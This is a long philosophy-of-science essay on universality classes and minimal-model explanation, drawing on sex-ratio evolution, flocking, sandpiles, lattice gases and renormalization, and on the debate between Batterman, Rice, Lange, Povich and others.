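In *Models of sex ratio evolution*, Seger and Stubblefield give an example in which a daughter takes twice the resources of a son, and a parent can raise either twelve sons or six daughters. If the population has equal numbers of each sex, a typical parent has four sons and four daughters. Sons and daughters are equally successful, so a parent with twelve sons has 50 per cent more grandchildren than a parent with eight offspring. Sons become more common until a typical brood has six sons and three daughters, a male share of two thirds. Selection for dividing resources equally between the sexes is strong by evolutionary standards. If the population devotes 49 per cent of its resources to sons, a parent who produces only sons already has a 2 per cent advantage.

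The model ignores almost everything about actual animals. It assumes an effectively infinite population with random mating and non-overlapping generations. Batterman and Rice emphasize one shared feature, a linear trade-off in which giving up one daughter always frees the same amount of resources for sons. Many other details do not affect the result. Suppose half of all sons die after their parents have finished caring for them. Each surviving son then has half as many competitors and twice as many offspring, so a parent gains nothing by changing the mix of sons and daughters. Polygamy does not matter either, because it changes how unequally males reproduce but not their average number of offspring.

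Seger and Stubblefield also check whether genetics could undermine the argument. The result is less obvious than it looks, because genes that favour sons accumulate in males, and in many species only the mother's genes influence the sex ratio. In one of their models, mothers with one variant of a gene have 20 per cent sons and mothers with the other have 60 per cent. The population settles at 50 per cent sons whether the first variant starts out very common or very rare. A quarter of females and a tenth of males then carry the first variant.

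These results answer Q2 for the details they cover. Q3 is harder to answer, because the results do not explain why so many species have a roughly linear trade-off.

### Where equal investment breaks down

Hamilton (1967) studied species in which Fisher's assumptions fail. In many small wasps and mites, a few mothers lay their eggs on the same host, their offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Brothers then compete for the same mates, so each extra son adds less to the mother's success than the one before.

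Suppose n mothers share each host and have equally large broods. One mother's brood has a fraction x of sons, and the others' broods have a fraction x*. Hamilton measured her success by adding her daughters to the females that her sons fertilize:

W = (1 − x) + [ x / (x + (n − 1)x*) ] × [ (1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − x*) ]

The second term multiplies her share of the sons on the host by the number of daughters there, both counted in units of one brood. At equilibrium she can gain nothing by departing from what the others do. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = x* gives

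x* = (n − 1) / 2n

With two mothers, a quarter of the offspring should be male, and with ten mothers, 45 per cent. With one mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton interprets as no more sons than she needs to fertilize her daughters. If two mothers each produced half sons and half daughters, either could increase her success by about 17 per cent by switching to a quarter sons. Hamilton surveyed wasps, beetles, mites and thrips that mate in this way and found strongly female-biased broods in almost every case.

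The formula can be rewritten as one half minus 1/2n, so Fisher's result returns gradually as the number of mothers grows. Local competition therefore resembles the irrelevant details of the previous section, whose effects fade as a system gets larger. But it also makes a species' genetic system matter. In wasps, males develop from unfertilized eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. This makes no difference to Fisher's result when mating is random across the whole population. Hamilton expected his formula to be only approximate for such species, and a computer simulation with two mothers gave about 0.21 instead of 0.25. Later work, including Taylor and Bulmer's (1980) derivation in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, confirmed the difference, and the exact value for two mothers is 3/14. The cause is inbreeding, which unequally affects the genes that mothers pass on through sons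 and through daughters when sons come from unfertilized eggs.

The result also depends on which genes control the sex ratio. Hamilton imagined a mutant Y chromosome whose sperm always reach the egg first, so that males carrying it have only sons. Daughters do not inherit the Y chromosome, so grandchildren through daughters do not help it spread, and Fisher's argument does not restrain it. Hamilton started with one mutant in a thousand males and assumed that each female has two offspring. By the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females was less than one and the population was effectively extinct. By Fisher's argument, a mutation elsewhere in the genome that disabled the mutant Y would spread, and Hamilton suggested that this may help explain why Y chromosomes so often contain few active genes.

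### A game between parents

Fisher's model is a game, in the sense that the best choice for one parent depends on what the others do. Hamilton pointed out that a parent able to choose would do best to produce only the sex currently in the minority. An imbalance in the sex ratio therefore corrects itself, whereas in the Ising model with positive coupling, a spin tends to agree with its neighbours, so a local majority can spread.

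The game determines the population's behaviour but not each parent's. Once the population invests equally in both sexes, W equals 1 for every value of x, so a parent with only daughters does as well as a parent with an even mix. Someone who knew the population's sex ratio therefore could not infer what any parent was doing. Under local competition, a parent's sex ratio does affect its success. If two mothers share each host and the population is at its equilibrium of a quarter sons, a mother who produces half sons is about 11 per cent less successful than one who produces a quarter.

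Parents do not have to understand the game, because natural selection makes the adjustment over generations. Strategic agents such as pricing programs may adjust by learning instead, and how they learn can then affect whether they reach the same outcome.

### Two senses of "universality class"

Batterman and Rice speak of universality classes in both of their cases, but the sex-ratio case has no renormalization step. Biologists do not group parents into blocks, replace each block with a summary and follow the result through a space of possible populations. An equal sex ratio is a fixed point only in the sense that evolution within a population stops there. Species with equal sex ratios therefore form a universality class in the broad sense that they share a large-scale behaviour, but nobody has shown that they form one in the strict sense.

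The reasons details drop out also differ. For a magnet near its critical point, one calculation covers all small changes to the couplings, because it gives the rate at which each change grows or shrinks. Biologists find the limits of Fisher's class one result at a time. Mortality drops out because two effects cancel, polygamy drops out because only averages count, and different kinds of inheritance need separate models. A new detail may need a new argument. The simulated value of 0.21 is an example, since the general formula did not indicate that unfertilized eggs would matter.

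This does not make the biological explanation weak. The premise that every offspring has one father and one mother holds exactly wherever all the young develop from fertilized eggs, and biologists can observe both species where it holds and species where it fails. Their models also predict how far the sex ratio should move when an assumption fails, and checking that prediction is a much better test than showing that many species have equal numbers of males and females. But whether an unexamined detail matters remains an open question, and calling the species a universality class should not imply that it has been settled.

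### Flocks and sandpiles

Rice has since explicitly defended the broad use in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, objecting to the common claim that the account applies only to renormalization. Rice adopts a loose definition from Kadanoff, under which systems belong to the same class if they show "an unexpected or deeply rooted identity of behavior". The main examples come from active matter, systems of units that propel themselves, such as birds, bacteria or the molecular motors in cells.

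Tamás Vicsek and colleagues proposed a minimal model of flocking in 1995. Particles move across a plane at constant speed. At every step, each particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance, plus a random error. When the errors are small, sparse particles form separate groups that drift in different directions, while dense particles all end up moving the same way, although nothing in the rules favours that direction. The average velocity is an order parameter, close to zero in the disordered state and close to one when nearly all the particles are aligned.

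According to Rice, membership of this class depends on whether the units propel themselves and align with their neighbours, whether their number stays constant, and whether the flock settles on one of many equivalent directions, but not on where the units get their energy. Rice cites a 2008 study in which particles that follow a fixed number of neighbours seemed to belong to the same class as particles that follow all others within a fixed distance.

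The evidence from the transition itself is weaker than Rice suggests. In 1995, Vicsek and colleagues measured critical exponents of about 0.45 for the noise and 0.35 for the density, as if the flock formed continuously, the way iron magnetizes as it cools. Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté reported in 2004 that the change is abrupt in larger simulations, and most physicists now accept this for the original model. The 1995 exponents therefore do not establish a shared critical point. Flocks may still have universal properties once they have formed, but showing this requires separate evidence.

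Rice's other example shows how further measurements can split what looked like a single class. In the sandpile model of Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld (1987), grains fall one at a time onto a grid. A site that becomes too full topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn and cause an avalanche. The sizes of the avalanches follow a power law. In 1991 S. S. Manna proposed a version in which the grains go to randomly chosen neighbours, and expected it to belong to the same class. The exponents for avalanche size are close, at about 1.29 for the original and 1.28 for Manna's version. But the exponent that relates an avalanche's size to the area it covers is about 1.06 in the original and 1.37 in Manna's version, so physicists now put them in separate classes. Two later sandpiles with almost entirely deterministic rules agree with Manna's on all the listed exponents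 to within a few per cent, so randomness in the rule is not a reliable guide to the class.

### Using a class that nobody has explained

In their 2014 article, Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation depends on showing why details are irrelevant. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* (2020), Rice separates this from the question of what justifies using an unrealistic model. He argues that if the model and its target belong to the same universality class, scientists are justified in using the model to find out what the behaviour depends on, even if nobody has explained why the class exists. Rice adds that a shared class is not necessary for an explanation, because a model can be justified in other ways, and not sufficient, because justifying a model's use does not by itself complete an explanation.

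Rice illustrates this with the Eden model of growth, which starts with one occupied site on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty site next to an occupied one. Its inventor, Murray Eden, acknowledged that the model's cells are identical, immobile and immortal. Even so, the model belongs to a well-studied class of growing surfaces, named after Mehran Kardar, Giorgio Parisi and Yi-Cheng Zhang, whose members roughen in the same way. The class has an exponent of 1/3 for how quickly roughness grows with time and 1/2 for how it depends on the width of the surface. Juan Bonachela and colleagues compared these exponents with measurements of bacterial colonies in 2011. Different strains had similar exponents, but one exponent did not reliably match the class. They therefore replaced the model's noise, which varied from moment to moment, with noise that stays fixed at each place. This put the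 model in a different class, which fitted the colonies better.

The mismatch counts in favour of Rice's approach, because it shows that measurements can refute the claim that the colonies belong to a given class. But the researchers chose the second class after seeing how the first had failed, so its fit to the same colonies is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new colonies would be.

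Under Kadanoff's loose definition, sharing a behaviour is enough to put two systems in the same class, so membership of the class cannot explain why they share it. Membership also does not justify using the model to predict what would happen under other conditions, since two systems can agree in every case observed so far and respond differently to a change. To support such predictions, scientists need independent evidence that the differences between the model and its target don't matter, which is what an answer to Q2 must provide.

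## Could shared features do the explaining after all?

The lattice gas and water share three features: locality, conservation and symmetry. Perhaps the lattice gas explains how water flows simply because it represents these features accurately. *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (Lange 2015) defends a view of this kind and raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. Replies to these objections successfully defend the account as an explanation of patterns across many systems, but are much less successful in defending it as an explanation of any one system.

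### Why water does not explain the lattice gas

Lange argues that if sharing a universality class were enough for the lattice gas model to explain water's flow, water's flow would equally explain the model's, because the relation is symmetric. Yet scientists never explain the behaviour of an "austere, minimal model" by citing that of a messy real system.

Someone who measured the exponent β for carbon dioxide could use it to estimate β for the three-dimensional Ising model. But an inference is not always an explanation, as an example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger shows. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can calculate either length from the other, but the explanation runs only from the pole's height to the shadow's length. Sharing a universality class also supports inferences both ways, so something else must determine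 the direction of explanation.

Lange thinks it arises because the model has the relevant features without the target's disturbing factors. Water in a real pipe, for instance, may contain bubbles or swirl near the inlet, and the lattice gas does neither. This distinguishes the model from the target, but it also means the model explains through the features they share.

McKenna replies in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Lange has misunderstood what these explanations are meant to explain, which is why many different fluids have a parabolic profile, not why any particular fluid has one. On this view, the lattice gas is one more instance of the pattern, alongside water and glycerine, and doesn't explain it. The explanation is the argument that the differences between them are irrelevant. The question of why the model explains the water, rather than the water explaining the model,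 therefore does not arise.

This answers the objection for patterns. But Batterman and Rice also apply their account to a single fluid flowing through a pipe, which they say shows "how minimal models can be used to understand real systems." McKenna agrees that someone who has explained the pattern can go on to explain particular fluids. The asymmetry is again unexplained at that step, because the argument for irrelevance applies equally to water and the lattice gas.

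Replying to critics of the book *Leveraging Distortions*, Rice (2022) accepts that much of the asymmetry comes from what the audience wants explained. This can't be the whole answer, since a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height even to someone who wants the height explained. The answer is more plausible for models, because a shadow depends on its flagpole, but neither water nor the lattice gas depends on the other. Each flows as it does because of its own features. Physicists study the lattice gas to learn about water because they know all its rules and can change them one at a time. The lattice gas then helps them find and convey the explanation of water's flow, which is close to Lange's view.

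### Is belonging to a class a shared feature?

Lange next objects that the account turns into the kind of view it was meant to replace. According to Batterman and Rice, a fluid behaves as it does because it belongs to a universality class, which means that repeated averaging takes it to a certain fixed point. Every member of the class, including the model, has this property, so it looks like one more common feature.

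McKenna answers with Batterman and Rice's distinction between how accurate a model has to be and what makes it explanatory. On a common features account, a model explains because it meets the conditions for accuracy. McKenna argues that flowing to the same fixed point may help to say why a model explains, but does not specify how accurate the model must be. An account can therefore mention a common feature without being a common features account.

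This reply depends on a narrow idea of accuracy. Lange could propose that a model is accurate enough if it flows to the same fixed point as its target. The model would then explain because it meets this condition, which is the form of account that Batterman and Rice reject. To avoid this, they would have to deny that flowing to a fixed point is a feature a model can represent accurately. So the disagreement remains, but it is now mostly about what counts as a feature.

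There is some reason to treat flowing to a fixed point differently from a property like the conservation of momentum. If we add up the digits of a whole number and repeat until only one digit remains, 738 and 4,581 both give 18 and then 9. Both are divisible by 9, as is every number that ends at 9, but ending at 9 hardly explains why. A better explanation is that 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so replacing a number with the sum of its digits never changes the remainder. Similarly, learning that two fluids reach the same fixed point explains little unless we also know what the averaging does to the differences between them. McKenna makes a similar point about the lattice gas, and it holds even if flowing to a fixed point counts as a feature.

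Still, the two sides can agree on all the mathematics and make the same predictions. In the case of the central limit theorem, a defender of common features would say that independence and the lack of a dominant component explain why totals of very different kinds are approximately Gaussian, and that the theorem is our evidence for this. Batterman and Rice would count the theorem as part of the explanation.

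Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, takes Lange's side on phase transitions themselves, and compares them to the ideal gas law. At low density, all gases obey

pV = nRT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Very different gases obey the same law because they all consist of huge numbers of molecules that follow the same mechanical laws. If renormalization also explains by finding what systems have in common, it is not a new kind of explanation.

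Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, agrees that common features play a part in both cases but finds an important difference. Gases share a kind of component, whereas fluids and magnets share only large-scale features, namely three dimensions and an order parameter with one component. In this respect they are more like a pendulum, a weight on a spring and an electric circuit with a coil and a capacitor. For small oscillations, all three obey the equation

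d²x/dt² = −ω²x

where x is an angle, a distance or an electric charge. Each oscillates with a period of 2π/ω, although they have no kind of component in common.

But physicists use what they know about each system to choose the right quantity to call x. With renormalization, they start from a crude picture of a magnet's components and show that most facts about them make no difference near the critical point. This justifies applying the result to fluids and alloys without assuming that they consist of anything like spins. Rodriguez concludes that Lange and Reutlinger are partly right, since the systems do share features, but that renormalization also explains why they need to share so few.

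It can be hard to find the shared features without renormalization. In the Ising model with no field, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged. Real fluids have no exact counterpart to this symmetry. As a fluid warms towards its critical point, the average of the liquid and vapour densities drifts, whereas the average of the two possible magnetizations in the model stays at zero. Physicists can remove part of this asymmetry by redefining the fluid's field and temperature, and the rest shrinks under repeated averaging. So if symmetry is a shared feature, the fluid has it only approximately, and only at large scales.

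### Does an explanation have to explain its own premises?

Batterman and Rice require answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3: why the shared features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share these features. Lange sees no need for these answers. He argues that an explanation of how a fluid flows that cites a symmetry is not "void or incomplete" just because it leaves us wondering why the fluid has that symmetry. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, adds that the requirement threatens an infinite regress. If citing anything that itself needs explaining is a mistake, nearly every explanation is mistaken, and Batterman and Rice do not say why theirs may stop where it does.

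Lange is right about single fluids. Someone who can derive the parabolic profile from the balance of momentum understands why water flows through a channel as it does. They do not need to know how glycerine flows or why molecules conserve momentum.

McKenna replies that without answers to the three questions, we could not tell whether the lattice gas resembles real fluids only by coincidence, so we would have no right to use it in an explanation. But this is about our reasons for trusting the model. A doctor may need a blood test to find out that an infection is causing a fever, but only the infection explains the fever. Comparing the lattice gas with measured flows would also give us some reason to trust it, even if nobody had answered Q2.

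Batterman has a better reply. Lange had supported a common features account by citing Michael Fisher's comparison of models to political cartoons, in which a good caricature emphasizes the most important features. Batterman agrees with this reading of Fisher but asks why those features are the important ones. The universality of phase transitions is the fact that the exponents depend on almost nothing except dimension and symmetry, so citing those two features only restates that fact.

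Rodriguez explicitly distinguishes two tasks. We can explain why a certain fluid has a β of about 0.33 by assigning it to a class and taking for granted that every member has this exponent. Explaining why the class depends only on the number of dimensions and the components of the order parameter is a different task. Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that a magnet's magnetization changes with temperature much as a fluid's density does near its critical point, with the magnetic field in the role of pressure. The analogy was correct, but nobody could yet explain why magnets and fluids behave so similarly.

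This defence works better for Q1 and Q2 than for Q3. To explain why any fluid with certain features has a parabolic profile, we have to show that its other details do not matter, but we do not have to know how many fluids have those features, or why. We need to know that only if we want to explain why parabolic profiles are so common. Ronald Fisher's argument about sons and daughters likewise does not depend on how many species meet its conditions.

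In any case, renormalization does not answer Q3. Povich gives the example of liquid crystals, whose molecules are often shaped like rods and tend to line up. These liquids therefore have a preferred direction, and physicists must modify the standard equations of flow to describe them. Water's lack of a preferred direction depends on facts about water, so averaging alone does not explain it.

In a 2022 reply, Rice narrowed the requirement so that only an explanation of universality has to show why details are irrelevant. In Rice's view, other explanations have to show at most that details are irrelevant, and only for the details that matter in the context.

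The example there, from Christopher Pincock, is that a monopoly charges more than competing firms would. Suppose consumers will buy Q units at a price of 90 − Q, and the Qth unit costs Q to make. Competing firms expand until the price equals the cost of the last unit, so they make 45 units and charge 45. For a monopoly, each extra unit also lowers the price of all the others, and so adds only 90 − 2Q to its revenue. It stops at 30 units and charges 60. If consumers become richer and will pay 30 more for every unit, the competitive price rises to 60 and the monopoly price to 80, so the monopoly still charges more. If someone asks about consumers' income, Rice says, the explanation should show that this comparison holds whatever they earn, but it need not explain why income is irrelevant. This concedes most of what Lange wanted for explanations of anything other than universality.

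### Explaining by dependence

Povich agrees that Batterman and Rice's models explain, but proposes that they do so by accurately representing what the behaviour depends on. Povich calls this the generalized ontic conception of explanation. "Ontic" comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that explaining something means fitting it into patterns that exist in the world, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

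The other part of the view comes from James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. If a magnet were a thin film instead of a solid block, its β would be about 1/8 instead of about 1/3, whereas painting it red would not change β. An explanation is better the more such questions it answers and the fewer irrelevant facts it includes. Salmon and Woodward were mainly concerned with causes, but Povich also allows non-causal dependence, because it is hard to see a conservation law as a cause.

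For Povich, such answers are explanatory only if they reflect a real dependence. If we learn that the flagpole's shadow is longer than we thought, with the sun in the same position, we can infer that the pole is taller than we thought, but its height does not depend on its shadow. This requirement also deals with Lange's first objection, because water and the lattice gas each depend on certain features but not on each other.

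Renormalization is then essential for discovering which features matter, but it is not part of what explains the behaviour. One of Povich's arguments for this is that renormalization shows that details are irrelevant, but not why. Povich gives the cerebellum as a comparison. It has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to be irrelevant to consciousness, and knowing this does not tell us why it is irrelevant.

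The comparison is fair to simulations. If simulations of a thousand different kinds of component all produced a Gaussian total, we would learn only that the differences between the components didn't matter. A renormalization calculation can also show why they don't matter. For independent components, rescaling shrinks the third cumulant by more than adding components increases it, so skewness has to fade. Povich concedes that, for the lattice gas, the line between showing that the differences don't matter and showing why is blurred.

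Another argument uses an analogy. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. To explain this, we do not have to say why their colour is irrelevant or why such different things are all round. The second of these seems right, and it supports the view that Q3 is optional. The point about colour is less convincing as a general lesson, as we can see by asking how fast the objects roll. If a ball rolls without slipping, its acceleration is

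a = g sin θ / (1 + k)

where θ is the angle of the slope, g is the acceleration due to gravity and k depends on how the ball's mass is distributed. For a uniform ball k is 2/5, and for a thin hollow shell it is 2/3. The ball's total mass and radius cancel out during the derivation, so anyone who can explain the acceleration in this way can already explain why they are irrelevant. The formula also reveals that being spherical is not the only thing that matters, because the shell accelerates about 16 per cent more slowly.

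As Batterman and Rice wanted, Povich's account allows models to explain while leaving out nearly all the detail, and the features they represent do not have to be causes. But it drops the idea that minimal models explain in a special way. On his account, even an explanation of universality does not have to include the reasons the omitted details are irrelevant. That seems too permissive, since much of the puzzle of universality is why so many differences have no effect.

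### What each view implies for the lattice gas

Povich argues that the lattice gas explains how fluids flow because it accurately represents the only relevant features, which are locality, conservation and symmetry. Rice thinks the gas's moving and colliding particles play almost no part in explaining universality, because radically different entities would have produced the same patterns. They disagree less than it seems, since Povich also regards the particular particles and collisions as irrelevant, and both would expect the same profile from any fluid with the right features.

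A small change to the model shows why it matters how we find those features. In the standard rule, three particles that meet at equal angles all turn by 60 degrees, as head-on pairs do. Suppose instead that only head-on pairs turn, and three particles that meet pass straight through each other. Collisions are still local and still conserve particles and momentum, and the grid has the same symmetry. Suppose also that the channel runs along one of the grid's directions. A collision can then remove a particle moving forwards along a row only if it also removes one moving backwards, so only the steady push along the channel can change the row's surplus of forward-moving particles. The walls therefore cannot slow the middle rows, and no steady parabola forms.

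So the three features are not enough, because the fluid must also have no additional conserved quantity of this kind. Povich can add this condition to the list, and the account will then be right about both versions of the model. But it would be very hard to guess that the condition belongs there without working out how the collision rule affects the flow. This supports Batterman and Rice's demand for a demonstration, at least as a safeguard, whether or not the demonstration is part of the explanation.

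The views differ when someone has the right list of features without the demonstration. A physicist might guess all the relevant features and find in experiments on dozens of fluids that nothing else seems to matter. On Povich's view, a model that represents these features already explains why the fluids flow alike. On Batterman and Rice's view it does not, because nobody has shown why the other details are irrelevant.

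They also differ over models that misrepresent the relevant features. Rice maintains that scientific models often drastically distort even the features that make a difference, and that using them can still be justified if they belong to the same universality class as the real system. The lattice gas could be an example. Real fluids behave the same way after a rotation through any angle, but the grid looks the same only after a rotation through a multiple of 60 degrees. Povich could reply that the relevant symmetry is that of the averaged flow. Six directions are enough to make the gas's viscosity the same in every direction, so the model is accurate at that scale. Whether the model distorts the symmetry depends on the scale at which we describe it, and the physics of the flow doesn't seem to settle which description a theory of explanation should use.

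A related disagreement is about how we learn what a behaviour depends on. A review of Rice's book in BJPS Review of Books contrasts Rice with Alisa Bokulich, who also thinks that unrealistic models can explain. Bokulich requires the model itself to represent how the behaviour depends on the relevant features, while Rice thinks we often learn this from how scientists interpret and use the model. The lattice gas fits Rice's description well, because a simulation on a six-direction grid does not show what would happen with less symmetry. Physicists learn that by comparing it with a square grid. However, this concerns how they discover the explanation, and Povich could accept it.

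Rice's recent position is closer to Povich's than the original dispute suggests. The philosopher Jennifer Jhun asked Rice about two models of lifetime income, one that uses only a person's years of education and one that also uses their parents'. Rice answered that the two models are probably in the same universality class if the parents' education makes no significant difference to the pattern of interest, and in different classes if it does. If so, we would have to know what a pattern depends on before we could say which systems belong to its class.

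For a market of trading programs, the choice between the two views therefore matters less than the evidence for dependence. If an economist finds that a price swing happened because the programs were following one another, that may explain the swing without any theory of universality. To extend the explanation to unexamined programs, the economist needs a reason to think that their differences will not matter, and a list of features shared by the programs already studied does not provide one.

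## Can such an explanation do without causes and parts?

An economist who explains a price swing by how strongly trading programs follow one another leaves out almost everything each program did. Explanations of critical exponents similarly leave out almost everything about the atoms. Some philosophers have concluded that such explanations are not causal, and others that they cannot be reduced to facts about a system's parts. Neither conclusion follows from the missing detail alone, because the explanations still depend on how the parts interact. Applying them to a real system also requires evidence that the system meets their conditions.

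### Causes

Batterman originally argued that renormalization explanations are noncausal because they ignore causal details. Reutlinger (2014), in *Why Is There Universal Macrobehavior?*, agrees that they are noncausal but rejects this reason. An explanation can ignore many causal details and still be causal. For example, when a sealed can bursts in a fire, we can know that the rising pressure of the gas inside caused it to burst without tracking any of the molecules.

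Reutlinger argues that the explanation is non-causal because it gets its power from mathematical operations that do not represent causes. In each round of renormalization, physicists replace one energy function with another. Reutlinger grants that the first function describes causal interactions. But it does not cause the second, and neither comes earlier in time, because both describe the same fluid.

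Defenders of causal explanation can reply that simplifying a description is never a causal process, so what matters is whether the simplified description still represents causes. Adding up a shop's daily losses isn't a causal process, but the total may be what bankrupted the shop. Similarly, after ten rounds of averaging, the energy function no longer describes individual molecules, but it still describes how regions of the fluid influence each other.

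An explanation can also cover many different systems and remain causal. Suppose a passenger holds a helium balloon on a string while the plane accelerates for take-off. The air presses harder towards the back of the cabin, which pushes the balloon forwards, and the string settles at an angle θ from the vertical, where

tan θ = a/g

Here a is the plane's acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the plane accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the string leans forwards by about 12 degrees. The angle is the same for hydrogen, or any other gas light enough to lift the balloon, because the mass of the gas cancels out. So the calculation shows that the choice of gas is irrelevant across a class of balloons, but the explanation is still about what pushes them.

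Lange gives the example of a mother who cannot divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, because 23 is not divisible by 3. No change in the laws of physics would let her do it. Critical exponents, by contrast, depend on physical facts such as how quickly the forces between molecules weaken with distance. If those forces weakened slowly enough, a fluid would have different exponents.

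Rice proposes another test, by which an explanation is noncausal if the main features it cites are noncausal, even if it also contains some causal information. Whether renormalization passes depends on what counts as a cause. The main features it cites are the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. These do not look like causes, but an experimenter can make a uniaxial magnet effectively two-dimensional by growing it as a film only a few atoms thick, which lowers its exponent β. The thickness of the film is a cause of the exponent if, as Woodward holds, a cause is anything we could change in order to change the result, but not if a cause has to be an earlier event.

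Whether an explanation needs causes also depends on the question it answers. Why this film has a smaller exponent than a solid block looks like a causal question, but why the exponent on a flat grid is 1/8 rather than 1/7 is a mathematical one. The arguments so far do not show that renormalization explanations as a whole are noncausal. Someone who wants to change a system's behaviour can largely ignore the dispute, because both sides agree about which changes would make a difference.

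### Parts

Batterman and the philosopher Margaret Morrison have argued that the explanation of universality is irreducible, meaning that an account of the system's components cannot replace it. On Ernest Nagel's standard account of reduction, one theory reduces to another if we can deduce the first from the second, using definitions that connect their vocabularies. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (Butterfield, 2014) defends a generous version, in which the deduction can be informal, can use advanced mathematics and only has to yield a close approximation to the reduced theory.

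An old argument against reduction is that one higher-level property, such as being money, can have many physical bases. According to Gresham's law, people who must accept two currencies at the same face value will spend the less valuable one and hoard the other. The currencies might be shells, coins or paper, which have no relevant physical property in common, so Gresham's law does not look like a law of physics. Universality seems to raise the same problem, because a magnet and a fluid share an exponent even though they are made of different kinds of components.

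Butterfield, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober, does not think this prevents reduction. If we can deduce a fluid's large-scale behaviour from facts about water molecules, and the same behaviour from facts about carbon dioxide molecules, we have two reductions. Two unrelated deductions would not explain why the two fluids behave alike. But renormalization applies one procedure to many starting points, and so produces what Butterfield calls a "conceptually unified family" of reductions.

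Butterfield's main example comes from particle physics. Physicists once thought it lucky that their best theories were renormalizable, which roughly means that they could remove the infinities from their calculations by adjusting a few measured quantities. Later work showed that the effects of non-renormalizable interactions dwindle at the energies accelerators can reach. A wide range of theories about much higher energies would therefore look renormalizable in experiments. The explanation covers a whole space of theories, but for each theory it is still a deduction of the coarser description from the finer one.

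### The role of infinity

Saatsi and Reutlinger try to rebut a more technical argument against reduction, which is that explanations of phase transitions rely on infinite limits, even though real materials contain a finite number of atoms. If the explanation works only for an infinite system, the theory of atoms seems unable to explain what finite systems do.

Infinity enters the explanation because physicists usually define a phase transition as a point where some quantity changes abruptly, in a mathematically exact sense. They calculate a magnet's properties from a sum with one term, exp(−E/kT), for each configuration of its spins, where E is the configuration's energy. A finite sum of smooth terms is itself smooth, so by this definition a finite magnet never has a phase transition, and neither does the water boiling in a kettle.

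A toy magnet shows how much difference this makes. Suppose N spins are locked together so that they all point up or all point down. In a field h, the two states have energies −Nh and +Nh, and the average magnetization per spin is

m = tanh(Nh/kT)

This curve is smooth for every finite N. As N goes to infinity, it becomes a sudden jump from −1 to +1 at h = 0. But the curve for a large finite magnet is already very close to a jump. If h is a thousandth of kT, a magnet with 100 spins has an average magnetization of only 0.10, while one with 10,000 spins is almost completely magnetized. Butterfield concludes from such cases that we can deduce the new behaviour by taking the limit, and that a slightly weaker form of it already appears in finite systems.

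The same is true of renormalization. Only an infinite system can stay at a fixed point, because a finite one shrinks with every round. A crystal a hundred million atoms wide measures a few centimetres. After twenty rounds of averaging over blocks two sites wide, it is still almost a hundred blocks across. By then, in the three-dimensional Ising class, the irrelevant difference that fades most slowly has shrunk to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size, so the crystal's microscopic details have almost disappeared even though it never reaches the fixed point.

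Batterman has particularly emphasised singular limits, where the behaviour at infinity differs in kind from the behaviour of every finite system. He recommended that we stop talking about reduction in these cases, though he later wrote that the singularities are "not genuine obstacles" to some general limiting relation between the theories. Butterfield warns that whether a limit is singular can depend on how we describe the system. For example, if we plot the toy magnet's m against Nh instead of h, magnets of every size fall on one smooth curve with no jump.

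Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, takes on the assumption on which the renormalization explanation most depends, that a system at its critical point looks the same at every scale. Franklin argues that lower-level facts can explain this scale invariance. A rough calculation for the flat Ising model illustrates how such an explanation might go. Consider a droplet of down spins surrounded by up spins. Every unit of its boundary separates two spins that disagree, which costs an energy of 2J, so a boundary of length ℓ multiplies the droplet's probability by exp(−2Jℓ/kT). But long boundaries can take more shapes, and the number of possible shapes grows roughly as 2.64^ℓ. Together these give a factor of

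[2.64 exp(−2J/kT)]^ℓ

At low temperatures the bracket is less than 1, and large droplets are exponentially rare. The bracket equals 1 at kT ≈ 2.06J, where the two effects balance and droplets of all sizes appear. The exact critical value is about 2.27J, and the estimate is too low mainly because it ignores how droplets affect each other.

Franklin still considers the higher-level renormalization explanation the best one for universality and does not want to replace it with a calculation of this kind. But we can trace what that explanation depends on down to the components.

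In *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, Sticker (2026) defends irreducibility. Sticker treats every scientific description as a projection, which groups different states together and omits the differences within each group. Newton's mechanics can be recovered from Einstein's as the special case of low speeds. Sticker argues that universality classes cannot be recovered from a microscopic description in this way, because the complete energy function for water "does not contain" the critical exponents.

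The critical exponents are not stated explicitly in the underlying physics, but neither are most consequences of any theory. The physicist Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model in 1944, long before modern renormalization, and the exact value of the exponent β followed within a few years. Sticker allows that physics may entail the exponents in principle and claims only that they cannot be obtained in practice without the right grouping, which Butterfield could accept. Rodriguez likewise separates whether physicists could in principle avoid infinite limits from what makes their current explanation a good one. Even if a finite calculation could replace the limits, the explanation would still work by showing which details do not matter.

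### From abstract spaces to real systems

Diagrams of renormalization usually show many paths converging on one fixed point. Franklin argues that such a picture explains less than it seems to, and distinguishes three things we might want to explain.

A specific question is about one system at a time, such as why water has these exponents or why this magnet has them. We can answer it by calculating the exponents from that system's energy function. A common question is why the systems agree, and to answer it we have to identify something they share and show that it is sufficient for the shared behaviour. An abstract question is why we should expect convergence in general, and the answer is that the paths in the space of possible systems converge.

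In Franklin's story, a traveller's hosts all tilt their youngest child's bed. The families' separate reasons answer only specific questions. But telling the traveller that communities tend to share customs would not help much, because this abstract answer explains the beds only if this community does share customs. Similarly, convergence in an abstract space explains nothing about real systems until we have reason to think that they lie on the converging paths.

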